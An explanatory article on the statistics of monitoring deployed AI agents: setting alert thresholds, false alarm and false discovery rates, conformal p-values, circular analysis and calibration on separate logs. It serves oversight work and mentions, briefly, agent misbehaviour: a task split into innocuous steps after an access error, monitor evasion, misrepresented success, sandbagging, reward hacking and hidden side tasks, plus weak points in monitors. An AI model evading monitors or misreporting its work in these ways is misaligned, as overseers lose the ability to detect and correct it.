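# Controlling false alarms from monitors on deployed AI systems when the alert threshold was tuned on the same logs

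## Monitors, alerts and what a false alarm rate means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a code repository and reading what they return. Agents produce far more logs than any staff could read, so some companies that run them use a monitor to check them. A monitor is a program or model that gives each piece of an AI system's activity a suspicion score. When a score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert and somebody reviews the case.

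An alert on benign activity is a false alarm. Someone has to review each one, and reviewers who see hundreds in a row may start to skim. Anyone who runs a monitor therefore wants a bound on how often false alarms will occur, and statisticians have several good ways to get one. Most of these methods assume that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the data it uses to judge the alerts. But a team may well pick a threshold that gives a manageable number of alerts on a few weeks of logs, then judge the monitor by the alerts from those same weeks. Whether a bound still holds in that case depends on which rate it limits and what the method assumes about the logs.

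### From trace to alert

A monitor usually scores a trace, which is the full record of one agent task, including messages, tool calls and results. It returns a number, say between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. If the number is above the threshold, the trace goes into a queue and a reviewer decides whether the agent did anything wrong. The team can tell whether an alert was false only from this review, and reviewers normally see only the traces that raised an alert. The team can therefore learn a lot about its false alarms but very little about what the monitor missed.

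OpenAI runs such a monitor on the coding agents its own staff use, and described it in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the monitor on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models. The monitor processes the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and suspicious cases go to human reviewers. In five months it covered tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts at moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

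These counts put an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, then at most about 1 trace in 20,000 raised a moderate alert, and there were some 45 such alerts a week. The published figures don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts were false, but even if all of them were, at most about 1 benign trace in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. The counts don't put a similar limit on the miss rate. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but that is a fairly weak test, and OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor also did not cover a small share of traffic, under 0.1%.

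Later figures come from a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had its new model GPT-6 Astra produce that turn afresh. The monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4. It gave severity 3 or above to 34 tasks (0.063%), against 73 (0.135%) when the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced the turn. It gave severity 1 or 2 to 13.62% of Astra's tasks. A company with 50,000 such tasks a week would have about 30 cases to review if it set the threshold at severity 3, and more than 6,800 if it set it at severity 1. The monitor and the traffic would be the same in both cases. (The simulated rate at severity 3 is well above the rate of moderate alerts in March, but the comparison means little: OpenAI simulated only tasks with at least one tool call, and had raised the number of categories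 it tracks from 6 to 11.)

An alert can pass through several layers of checks before it reaches a reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a current system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. These are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally the human response. Layering is one way to reach a low false alarm rate without running the more demanding checks on every trace. If the first layer passes on 1% of benign traces and the next clears 99% of those, 1 benign trace in 10,000 gets through both. For counting reviews, the whole stack is a single monitor, and its false alarm rate is the rate at the point where a review takes place.

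A false alarm can also do more than take up a reviewer's time. The most urgent alerts in OpenAI's internal system page the security team. In September 2026, OpenAI extended the same approach to outside customers' use of Astra. There, a potentially severe detection can automatically pause or end the customer's conversation.

### The running example and its error rates

Suppose a company's agents produce 50,000 traces a week, and its safety team tunes the monitor on eight weeks of logs, or 400,000 traces. The team sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of scores, which is 4,000 traces over the eight weeks, or 500 a week. About five traces a week are harmful, though the team does not know which ones or how many. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80% of them, or four a week.

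Before the team can count its errors, it has to choose an alarm unit, which is the item that gets one review when it triggers an alert. The unit could be a single request to the model, a whole trace or a week of traffic, and a rate per request differs from a rate per trace. IT Brief UK describes one case in which an agent met an "Access is denied" error and split the building of a payload into small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. This is some reason to score whole traces, and the running example uses the trace as its alarm unit.

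People informally use "false alarm rate" to mean any of four quantities, which can have very different values for the same monitor in the same week.

| Quantity | Definition | Running example, at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign units that raise an alert | 1% of 49,995 benign traces |
| False alarms per week | Number of benign units that raise an alert in a week | About 500 |
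| False discovery proportion (FDP) | Share of a given set of alerts that are false | About 500 of 504, or 99.2% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected value of the FDP, counted as zero when there are no alerts | About 99.2% |

(Flagging the top 1% of all traces and having an FPR of 1% are strictly different things, but they nearly coincide here because almost every trace is benign.)

An engineer checking how often the monitor flags ordinary work needs the FPR, and 1% sounds low. A manager staffing the review queue needs the weekly count. A reviewer deciding whether an alert is real needs the FDP, the share of alerts that are false, which is more than 99% here.

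The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all traces that are harmful. Write π for the base rate and c for the share of harmful traces that the monitor catches. Then, roughly,

FDP ≈ FPR × (1 − π) / [FPR × (1 − π) + c × π].

In the running example, π is 5 in 50,000, or 0.0001, and c is 0.8. The harmful traces contribute 0.00008 to the denominator and the benign ones contribute 0.01, which is 125 times as much. Improving c can't change this ratio much, because even a monitor that caught all five harmful traces would still raise 500 false alarms.

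If the team wanted only one alert in five to be false, it could have one false alert a week alongside its four true ones. One false alarm among 49,995 benign traces is an FPR of about 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%, which is 500 times lower than the FPR at the current threshold. The monitor would also have to keep catching four out of five harmful traces at the stricter threshold, which would be difficult because raising a threshold can only reduce the number it catches.

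In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models audit agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. At an FPR of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose). An auditor that caught 80% at that FPR would raise one false alarm for every sixteen catches on a test set where half the transcripts were bad, but about 2,500 false alarms a week for four catches in the running example. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not look feasible where it matters to catch nearly every case.

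Harmful traces can be much more common than five in 50,000. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% each. If a team counted one of those behaviours as harmful, and it appeared in 2% of the team's 50,000 weekly traces, there would be 1,000 harmful traces a week. A monitor that caught 800 of them at an FPR of 1% would raise about 490 false alarms, so 38% of its alerts would be false instead of 99%. For only one in five alerts to be false, its FPR would have to be about 0.4%. The rarer and graver the behaviour a monitor is for, the stricter its threshold has to be. Severity 4, the top level of OpenAI's scale, is an extreme case. It is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, and according to OpenAI it has only ever fired as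 a false positive or in synthetic tests. Every alert at that level on real activity has therefore been false, even though the FPR must be close to zero.

The FDP and the FDR look similar in the table, and they are nearly equal for a queue of 500 alerts, but they can differ widely when there are few alerts. Suppose the strict threshold produces four true alerts every week and an average of one false alarm a week, with false alarms occurring independently of one another. In about 37% of weeks there are no false alarms, so the FDP is zero. In about 26% of weeks there are two or more, so the FDP is a third or higher. The FDR is the average FDP over all weeks, about 17%. This is slightly lower than the 20% obtained by dividing the average number of false alarms by the average number of alerts. A guarantee on the FDR applies to the long-run average, and the FDP in any given week may be considerably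 higher.

When a team has limited time for review, the FDR is arguably the rate to control. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, using the example of a bank that has to check by hand each transaction its system marks as likely fraud. Every check costs money, so the bank should care what share of its checks it wastes on legitimate transactions. Reading agent logs is also expensive, even when models do it. Hall and Thompson report that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on API credits to analyse one incident, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and a large message board.

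The FPR still has a practical advantage because it depends only on how the monitor scores benign traces, which the team has in abundance. The FDP also depends on how many harmful traces there are and how many the monitor catches, and with five harmful traces a week the team will hardly know either number. Most methods for bounding any of these rates therefore start from the benign scores.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

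Suppose the team has set aside and scored n benign traces, and a new trace arrives. The team wants to know how surprising the new score would be if the new trace were also benign. It has no formula for the distribution of benign scores, and is unlikely to find one when the monitor is a language model. It can still get an exact answer if the scores are exchangeable.

Random quantities are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent quantities, such as cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. Each ace dealt makes the next card less likely to be an ace, yet every order of the cards is equally likely. For agent logs, exchangeability means that someone given the n old benign scores and the new one, without dates, could not use the scores to help guess which is new. Drift,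 a change over time in the distribution of benign activity, breaks exchangeability.

We assume for now that no two of the n + 1 scores, the n old ones and the new one, are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. It is therefore the highest with probability 1/(n + 1) and among the top r with probability r/(n + 1).

Suppose the threshold is the r-th largest of the n old scores. The new score exceeds it exactly when fewer than r of the old scores are higher than the new one, which puts the new score among the top r of all n + 1. A benign trace therefore raises an alert with probability r/(n + 1). If ties can occur, the probability is at most r/(n + 1), because a score equal to the threshold does not exceed it.

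In the running example, suppose the team sets aside 49,999 benign traces, about one week's worth. If it puts the threshold at the 500th largest of their scores, a new benign trace will exceed the threshold with probability at most 500/50,000, or 1%. To get an FPR of 1 in 50,000, the team has to put the threshold at the largest score.

The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the monitor. A monitor that output random numbers would also satisfy the bound, but it would catch almost nothing. The argument does require the old scores and the new one to be interchangeable, including in how the team produced them. If somebody adjusted the monitor until those particular old traces scored low, then the new trace, which was not used in the adjustment, is no longer one of n + 1 interchangeable items.

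### From ranks to p-values

The rank argument gives a yes or no at one threshold. A p-value is often more convenient because it gives each trace a number that works with any threshold. A p-value for the hypothesis "this trace is benign" is a number p between 0 and 1, computed from the data, such that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that p is at or below t is at most t, for every t from 0 to 1. For example, a benign trace has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less.

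To turn a rank into a p-value, count how many of the n old scores are at least as high as the new score s, add one, and divide by n + 1:

p = (1 + number of old scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

This is the conformal p-value. (Bates and colleagues reverse the inequality because a low score marks an outlier in their setting.) The p-value is valid by the argument above. It is at most r/(n + 1) exactly when at most r − 1 of the old scores are as high as s, which means that s exceeds the r-th largest old score. For a benign trace, the probability of that is at most r/(n + 1).

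Ten scores are enough to see it work. Let the old benign scores be

0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.38, 0.52, 0.71.

A new trace scores 0.45. Two of the old scores, 0.52 and 0.71, are at least as high, so p = (1 + 2)/11, or about 0.27. More than a quarter of benign traces would look this suspicious, so there is little reason to review this one. Another trace scores 0.93, above all ten old scores, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/11, or about 0.09.

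Without the added one, the trace at 0.93 would get a p-value of zero, as if no benign trace could ever score that high. In fact, a new benign trace has a 1 in 11 chance of outscoring all ten old ones. With only ten old scores, no new score can get a p-value below 1/11. An alert at the 1% level needs at least 99 benign traces for comparison, and an alert at the level of 1 in 50,000 needs at least 49,999. At that level, harmful traces left in the comparison set also begin to matter. If the team used a raw week of logs without removing them, the four or so with very high scores would rank at the top. A new harmful trace that scored below those four would get a p-value of at least 5 in 50,000 and would raise no alert.

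Bates and colleagues stress that the p-values are valid only on average over all the comparison sets a team might have collected, because the probability in the definition runs over the old scores as well as the new one. A real team collects one set and keeps using it. Suppose many teams each draw ten independent benign scores and raise an alert whenever a new score beats all ten. Their average FPR is 1/11. But with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, none of a team's ten scores falls in the top fifth of the benign distribution, and that team will have an FPR above 20% for as long as it keeps the set. A larger set makes this error much smaller but does not remove it. Because every new trace is compared with the same set, the error does not average out over the 50,000 traces of a week.

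A p-value is also easy to misread as the probability that the trace is benign. In the running example, about 500 benign traces and four harmful ones have a p-value of 0.01 or less each week. A trace picked at random from this group has a more than 99% chance of being benign.

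## What goes wrong when the same logs set the threshold and judge the alerts

The safety team in the running example used all 400,000 traces from its eight weeks of logs to set the threshold. It will be tempted to reuse them to judge the monitor, in one of four common ways. It can report the share of traces that the monitor flagged. It can try many versions of the monitor on the logs and report the results of the best one. It can compute a p-value for a trace because the monitor flagged it. It can also search the logs for the worst hour and test whether that hour is unusual. Reporting the flagged share is harmless as long as nobody treats it as evidence of how good the monitor is, but the other three practices can leave the true error rate far above the reported one.

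### Double dipping

Neuroscientists have had this problem with brain scans. A scan measures activity at around 100,000 points, called voxels, so researchers often select the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying and analyse only those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that using the same data for selection and analysis distorts the results if the selection favours one result even when there is no real effect. They called this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping.

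Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem on brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify both the category of object and the judgment the person was making with more than 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same analysis gave equally good results, because the test half had influenced which voxels were selected even though the classifier was not trained on it. When they selected voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy was still about 75% for the object category but fell to chance for the judgment, so the original analysis had made a real effect and a spurious one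 look equally strong. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

Using data twice is not always circular. If reviewers read all 4,000 flagged traces and judge 3,968 of them benign, the FDP for those eight weeks is 99.2% no matter how the team chose its threshold, because the reviewers' verdicts do not come from the monitor's scores. But if the team then moved the threshold to wherever the verdicts looked best, the FDP above the new threshold would be an optimistic forecast for the next eight weeks.

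*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes a circular analysis that is harder to spot. Researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons, split the group by baseline activity, and then find that the quiet neurons became more active. Some of those neurons were probably quiet at baseline only by chance and would have become more active anyway. A safety team would make the same mistake if it took its 4,000 highest-scoring traces, rewrote the monitor's prompt, rescored them, and credited the new prompt with the drop in scores. If the scores contain any randomness, those traces would score lower on average the second time even with the old prompt.

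### A threshold read off the logs

Suppose the team fixed the monitor's scoring method before looking at these logs, and used the logs only to find the score that 1% of traces exceed. The monitor then flags 1% of the logs because the team set it to do so. It would also flag 1% if its scores were random numbers or if half of the traces were harmful, so the 1% rate is not evidence about the monitor's accuracy or the number of harmful traces.

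The threshold is still sound. Of the old scores, 4,000 are above it, so by the rank argument a future trace that is exchangeable with the old ones will score above it with probability at most 4,001/400,001, or 1.0002%. If the traces are also independent, 95% of thresholds chosen this way have a true alert rate between 0.97% and 1.03%. The team can reasonably forecast about 500 alerts a week, but it can't test that forecast by counting the alerts in the same eight weeks.

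With fewer traces, the threshold is much less reliable. METR used this kind of rule in January 2026 in a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, which measures how often agents can complete a hidden side task without a monitor catching them. For each pairing of an agent with a monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of "innocent" runs, in which the agent did only its main task. The same innocent runs set the threshold and supply the 5% figure, and METR reports no FPR on other innocent runs. (The catch rates come from different runs, in which the agent also had a side task.)

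METR notes that even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold. If the runs were independent and six of the 120 scored above the threshold, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4% to 10.6%. The real range may well be wider, since the evaluation had only six main tasks. This uncertainty also widens the confidence intervals on METR's results. They were at most about 10 percentage points wide with the thresholds held fixed, but up to about 50 points wide when METR resampled the runs and recomputed the threshold each time.

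### Harmful traces in the tuning logs

The team wants 1% of benign traces to exceed its threshold, but it set the threshold to flag the top 1% of all traces, including about 40 unlabelled harmful ones. Harmful traces tend to score high, so they push the threshold up. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than the team intended, but it also misses more harmful traces.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out the size of the effect. If the logs contain n₀ benign and n₁ harmful traces and the team aims for an FPR of α, then the actual FPR is at most

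α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those harmful traces that score at or below the threshold. In the running example F is 0.2, because the monitor misses one harmful trace in five, and the bound comes to 0.992%. Over eight weeks that means 3,968 false alarms instead of 4,000, which hardly matters.

At a strict threshold, though, some harmful traces use up the few available flags and leave others unflagged, as happened in the single raw week of logs. For an FPR of 1 in 50,000, the team would flag only the top eight of its 400,000 traces. Those would probably all be harmful, and the monitor would catch about one harmful trace a week instead of four.

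Contamination can in principle lower the threshold instead, if harmful traces score lower than benign ones. An agent good at fooling the monitor might produce such traces. But with only 40 harmful traces in 400,000, the bound would rise from 1% to just 1.0001% even if all 40 scored below the threshold.

Cleaning the logs carelessly can do more harm than the contamination. If the team deleted all 4,000 flagged traces as suspicious and set a new threshold at the top 1% of the rest, the FPR would nearly double, to about 2%, because almost all of the deleted traces were benign. Bashari and colleagues suggest labelling a small number of the highest-scoring traces, such as 50, and removing only the harmful ones.

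### The best of many monitors

So far the team has used the logs only to place a threshold on a fixed score. In practice, the team will probably also use them to choose the monitor's prompt, its underlying model or the features that go into the score.

Suppose the team writes 16 prompts and doesn't know that each has an FPR of exactly 1%. It runs all 16 on 10,000 traces that reviewers have confirmed as benign and keeps the prompt with the fewest false alarms. Each prompt raises 100 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the prompts err independently, the lowest of the 16 counts will average about 82, which is about 1.77 standard deviations below 100. The team will then report an FPR of about 0.82%, but in later weeks the chosen prompt will have an FPR of 1%.

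More generally, the best of M equally good candidates looks better than it is by about

κ × (standard error of one candidate's measured rate),

where κ is the expected value of the largest of M independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. This is a special case of a model by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In the full model the candidates can differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. They can also share errors. Prompts that are rewrites of one another tend to go wrong on the same traces, and an error common to all of them gives none of them an advantage, so the optimism is smaller than it would be with independent errors.

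If the team expects to count k false alarms, the winner's apparent FPR is too low by a fraction of about κ/√k. At a true FPR of 1%, k is about 4,000 on all 400,000 traces, and the best of 16 prompts would appear to have an FPR of 0.97%, which is close enough. At a true FPR of 1 in 50,000, k is only 8. The winner would then show three or four false alarms on average, so its apparent FPR would be less than half the true one. Catch rates have the same problem because harmful traces are so scarce. Even if the team had identified all 40 harmful traces and tried 16 prompts that each catch 80% of such traces, the best of them would appear to catch about 90%.

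Hu and Tang measured the effect in a pre-registered experiment. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, each time keeping the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for monitors of AI agents. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, they searched 15 prompts on three models and found that further tuning generally led to overfitting and no better results on held-out data.

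According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a prompt can overfit even though nobody retrains the model. Choosing a prompt is much like choosing a setting for a conventional classifier, and it biases the estimate in the same way if the same labelled data are used for both choosing and reporting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the estimate should measure how the whole procedure, including tuning, will perform on fresh data. The top candidate's score on the tuning data can be a poor guide to that performance.

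When an algorithm fits the score to the logs, it in effect searches a vast number of candidate scores, and the apparent accuracy of the one it picks can be entirely due to overfitting. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a linear classifier in 100 dimensions can perfectly separate 100 data points into two groups even when both groups come from the same distribution. An activation probe may use thousands of numbers for each trace, so it could separate 40 harmful traces from 1,000 benign ones in its own training logs without having learned anything about harm.

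### A p-value for a flagged trace

A conformal p-value is valid for a trace chosen without regard to its score, but a flagged trace is in the queue because of its score. With the threshold at the top 1%, every trace in the queue, benign or not, has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. A p-value of 0.01 therefore adds no information beyond the alert itself. A p-value of 0.001 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because about one in ten of the benign traces in the queue will have a p-value that low.

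*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives a simple version of the problem. Scientists measure many quantities, each with standard normal noise, and test only those whose measured value is above 1 or below −1. The usual test at the 5% level declares an effect when the value is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which is wrong for 5% of all quantities with no real effect. But only about 32% of those quantities pass the first cut, and they include all the errors, so the test is wrong for 0.05/0.32, or about 16%, of the quantities with no real effect that the scientists test. To bring this back to 5%, they would have to raise the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41. The paper proposes the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

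This mistake does harm when someone treats the p-value as further evidence about a flagged trace, for instance when deciding whether to page the security team or pause a customer's conversation. The monitor still flags 1% of benign traces, so the mistake doesn't add false alarms or lengthen the review queue.

Comparing flagged items with fresh data does not prevent excess false positives. Cao, Dang and Vo (2026), in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, tested a neural network that flags items far from the centre of the normal data. They set its threshold on the training data and compared each flagged item with normal data that was not used to set it. Ordinary p-values for the flagged items still gave false positive rates well above the 5% target on synthetic data, five tabular datasets and five categories of images. Each flagged item was used both to raise the alert and to confirm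 it, so a valid p-value has to account for the monitor having flagged the item.

### The worst hour in eight weeks

A team may also look for bursts of suspicious activity. In the running example, about 300 traces arrive each hour and about three raise an alert. Suppose someone scrolls through the logs and finds an hour with ten alerts. If traces are independent and each has a 1% chance of raising an alert, ten or more alerts occur in about one hour out of 1,000, so that hour has a p-value of about 0.001.

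But eight weeks contain 1,344 hours. If nothing is wrong and the hours are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a p-value of 0.001 or less is

1 − 0.999^1,344 ≈ 0.74.

About three out of four uneventful eight-week logs will therefore contain an hour like this. In half of all such logs, the worst hour will have a p-value of about 0.0005 or less. A p-value of 0.001 is thus roughly what the team should expect from the worst hour of two months in which nothing happened. It would have been strong evidence of a change if the team had named the hour in advance, perhaps because it was the first hour after a new model went live.

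The search is wider still if the team can choose where a stretch begins and how long it lasts, because it could then find a bad twenty minutes or a bad weekend. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes the same practice in brain-wave research, where one early paper openly stated that its time windows were chosen after inspecting the data. The *Lessons* adds that researchers often go back and forth between looking at the data and testing them for months, until they lose track of which came first. A safety team that keeps a dashboard open for eight weeks could easily do the same, and would then not know how many stretches of log it had looked at before it found the one it flagged.

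## Setting the threshold on separate logs

The team can avoid most of these problems by keeping some of its logs out of the tuning. It splits the logs into two parts and develops the monitor on one. It then freezes the score by fixing the prompt, the model and anything else that affects the number a trace receives. The team scores the other part, the calibration logs, only after this freeze, and sets the threshold from the benign traces in them. It deploys the monitor with the same score and threshold.

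The rank argument then applies, because a calibration trace and a new benign trace go through the same fixed program and neither influenced how the team built it. This holds however many prompts the team tried and however badly it overfitted its tuning logs. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) belongs to a branch of statistics that looks for the classifier with the fewest misses under a cap on the false alarm rate. It gives a minimum number of benign units for setting the threshold but no minimum for the data used to fit the score. A team that tuned its monitor on twenty traces could still get a valid threshold, though the monitor would probably catch very little.

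In the running example, suppose the team tunes on the first seven weeks and keeps the eighth, about 50,000 traces, for calibration. For an FPR of 1%, it sets the threshold at the 500th largest benign score. The week also contains about five unlabelled harmful traces. To exclude them from the count, reviewers can read down from the highest score and stop at the 500th benign trace, after about 504 traces instead of all 50,000. A harmful trace below that point only means that the week contains one fewer benign trace than the team assumes.

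The team also has to keep related traces on the same side of the split. Agents often attempt the same task several times, and if some attempts go into tuning and others into calibration, the calibration traces are not independent of the tuning traces. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found this kind of overlap in a published dataset for predicting when a model will refuse a request. Of the 969 requests in its test set, 207 also appeared in the training data, so Gao reported results separately for the other 762.

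### The guarantee for one calibration set

The rank argument bounds the FPR only on average over calibration sets, which is little comfort to a team whose one set is unlucky. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set out this average guarantee next to a stronger one. Write FPR(T) for the true FPR at the threshold T that a calibration set produces. The average guarantee is

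E[FPR(T)] ≤ α,

where α is the target and E is the mean over calibration sets. The high-probability guarantee is

P[FPR(T) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of calibration sets that the team will allow to fail, often 5%.

To see how far the FPR can differ from its average, suppose the m benign calibration traces are independent, no two scores are equal, and T is the r-th largest score. For each trace, let u be the share of all benign activity that would score higher than it. A randomly picked benign trace is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of benign activity, so the m values of u are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The trace that sets the threshold has the r-th largest score, so it has the r-th smallest u. Its u is also the FPR, so the FPR is the r-th smallest of m uniform draws.

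That quantity follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1), in agreement with the rank argument. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result for split conformal prediction, in which the score is fixed before the calibration data are used. The Beta distribution is exact if there are no ties and otherwise gives a bound on the error. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a calibration set gives an error rate well above that mean.

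The tail is easy to calculate. The FPR exceeds some value q exactly when at most r − 1 of the m draws fall below q, so

P[FPR(T) > q] = Σ C(m, j) q^j (1 − q)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m.

If a team sets its threshold at the fourth-highest score among 399 benign traces, its FPR will average 4/400, or 1%, across calibration sets. But the true FPR is above 1% for about 43% of calibration sets, and above 1.93% for one in twenty. A team with one of those worst sets would get more than 960 false alarms a week when it expected about 500. To be 95% confident that its FPR is at most 1%, the team would have to raise the threshold to the highest of the 399 scores. Its FPR would then average 0.25%, and it would miss more harmful traces than it would with an FPR of 1%.

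With more traces, the stronger guarantee costs much less:

| Benign calibration traces | Rank of the threshold for an average FPR of 1% | FPR that 1 set in 20 exceeds | Rank for an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence | Average FPR at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 2.98% | None | None |
| 399 | 4 | 1.93% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 1,999 | 20 | 1.39% | 13 | 0.65% |
| 49,999 | 500 | 1.07% | 464 | 0.93% |

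With a full week of calibration logs, the team in the running example can get the high-probability guarantee just by raising its threshold from the 500th to the 464th largest score, so it has little reason not to.

Statisticians also use simpler formulas that hold for any target, but these give loose bounds when alerts are rare. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a common one, in which the error rate exceeds α + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. For 399 traces, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, this bound is 7.1%, compared with 1.93% from the Beta distribution. The team would need about 15,000 traces to reduce the added margin to one percentage point. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses exact rank probabilities for this reason.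 It also warns against simply choosing a threshold that flags no more than α of the calibration units. With 399 traces and a target of 1%, that method sets the threshold at the fourth largest score, and the false alarm rate then exceeds the target 43% of the time.

The high-probability guarantee needs a stronger assumption than the average guarantee. Gao notes that the calibration units have to be independent, not just exchangeable. If 400 shuffled traces come from an agent attempting 40 tasks ten times each, and the attempts at each task get nearly the same score, the traces are still exchangeable because each is equally likely to rank anywhere among the rest. But they contain about as much information as 40 independent traces, so the FPR can stray much further than the calculation for 399 suggests.

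### How many benign units a threshold needs

The strictest threshold that a calibration set can supply is its highest score. With the threshold there, the true FPR exceeds α only if none of the m calibration scores falls in the top α of benign activity. For independent units the probability of that is (1 − α)^m. For it to be at most δ, the team needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this comes to 29 benign units for a target of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The average guarantee requires only 1/(m + 1) ≤ α, which gives 9, 19 and 99 units. For small targets, 95% confidence takes about three times as many units.

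For the strict threshold in the running example, an FPR of 1 in 50,000, the formula gives 149,786 benign traces, or three of the team's eight weeks. Reviewers reading from the highest score down could stop at the first benign trace, probably after a dozen or so harmful ones. But the threshold would depend on that one trace. If a reviewer mistook a harmful trace for a benign one, the threshold would be too high, and the monitor could miss most of what it is meant to catch.

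When a team has fewer units than the minimum, the only threshold that gives the guarantee is one that no trace can exceed. This happened when Gao tested monitors on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks for web-browsing agents. Gao had 23 independent benign units for calibration, which was too few even for a target of 10%. The monitors ranked cases fairly well, and the main one scored a failing case above a successful one about 87% of the time. Gao nevertheless left every threshold at infinity and reported that the monitors had abstained, rather than counting their FPR of zero as a success, because they could not raise an alert.

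### Steps, traces and longer units

So far each trace has had a single score. Many monitors instead score every step of a trace and raise an alert as soon as one step exceeds the threshold. If each step of a benign trace has probability p of a false alarm, and the n steps are independent, the whole trace raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 5%, Gao calculates a false alarm rate per trace of 22.6% with five steps, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. In the running example, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign steps would flag 9.6% of benign traces with ten steps each. Reviewers would get about 4,800 false alarms a week instead of 500.

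Steps in a real trace are seldom independent, so the formula is only a guide. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step, the rate for a ten-step trace could be anywhere from 5%, if the same traces trigger false alarms at every step, to 50%, if no trace has more than one false alarm. Scoring more steps would not help the team narrow this range, because the rate per step does not determine the rate per trace.

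One false alarm can also cause others. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for machine-maintenance agents that checks one window of data at a time and abstains if the window looks abnormal. Rejected windows are left out of the history, so one rejection can lead to more. When the threshold was set per window, the abstention rate on clean data missed its 5% target. Setting the threshold on whole trajectories, each covering a machine's full record, kept the rate below 5% for every monitor on the two datasets in the comparison. A further dataset had only two trajectories, but the method needed 19.

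The team should therefore calibrate on the alarm unit, here the trace. It scores each calibration trace by its highest-scoring step and sets the threshold at the r-th largest of these maxima. A new trace raises an alert if any step exceeds the threshold, that is, if its maximum score does. The steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way, as long as the traces meet the usual conditions.

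This threshold is higher than one set per step, so an agent that does something harmful in a single step has to look more suspicious before the monitor raises an alert. Long traces are also more likely to raise a false alarm because they have more chances to do so, and the guarantee covers only the mix of lengths in the calibration logs. Schirmer and colleagues also note that using one threshold for every step doesn't account for scores that tend to rise or fall over a sequence. They suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work.

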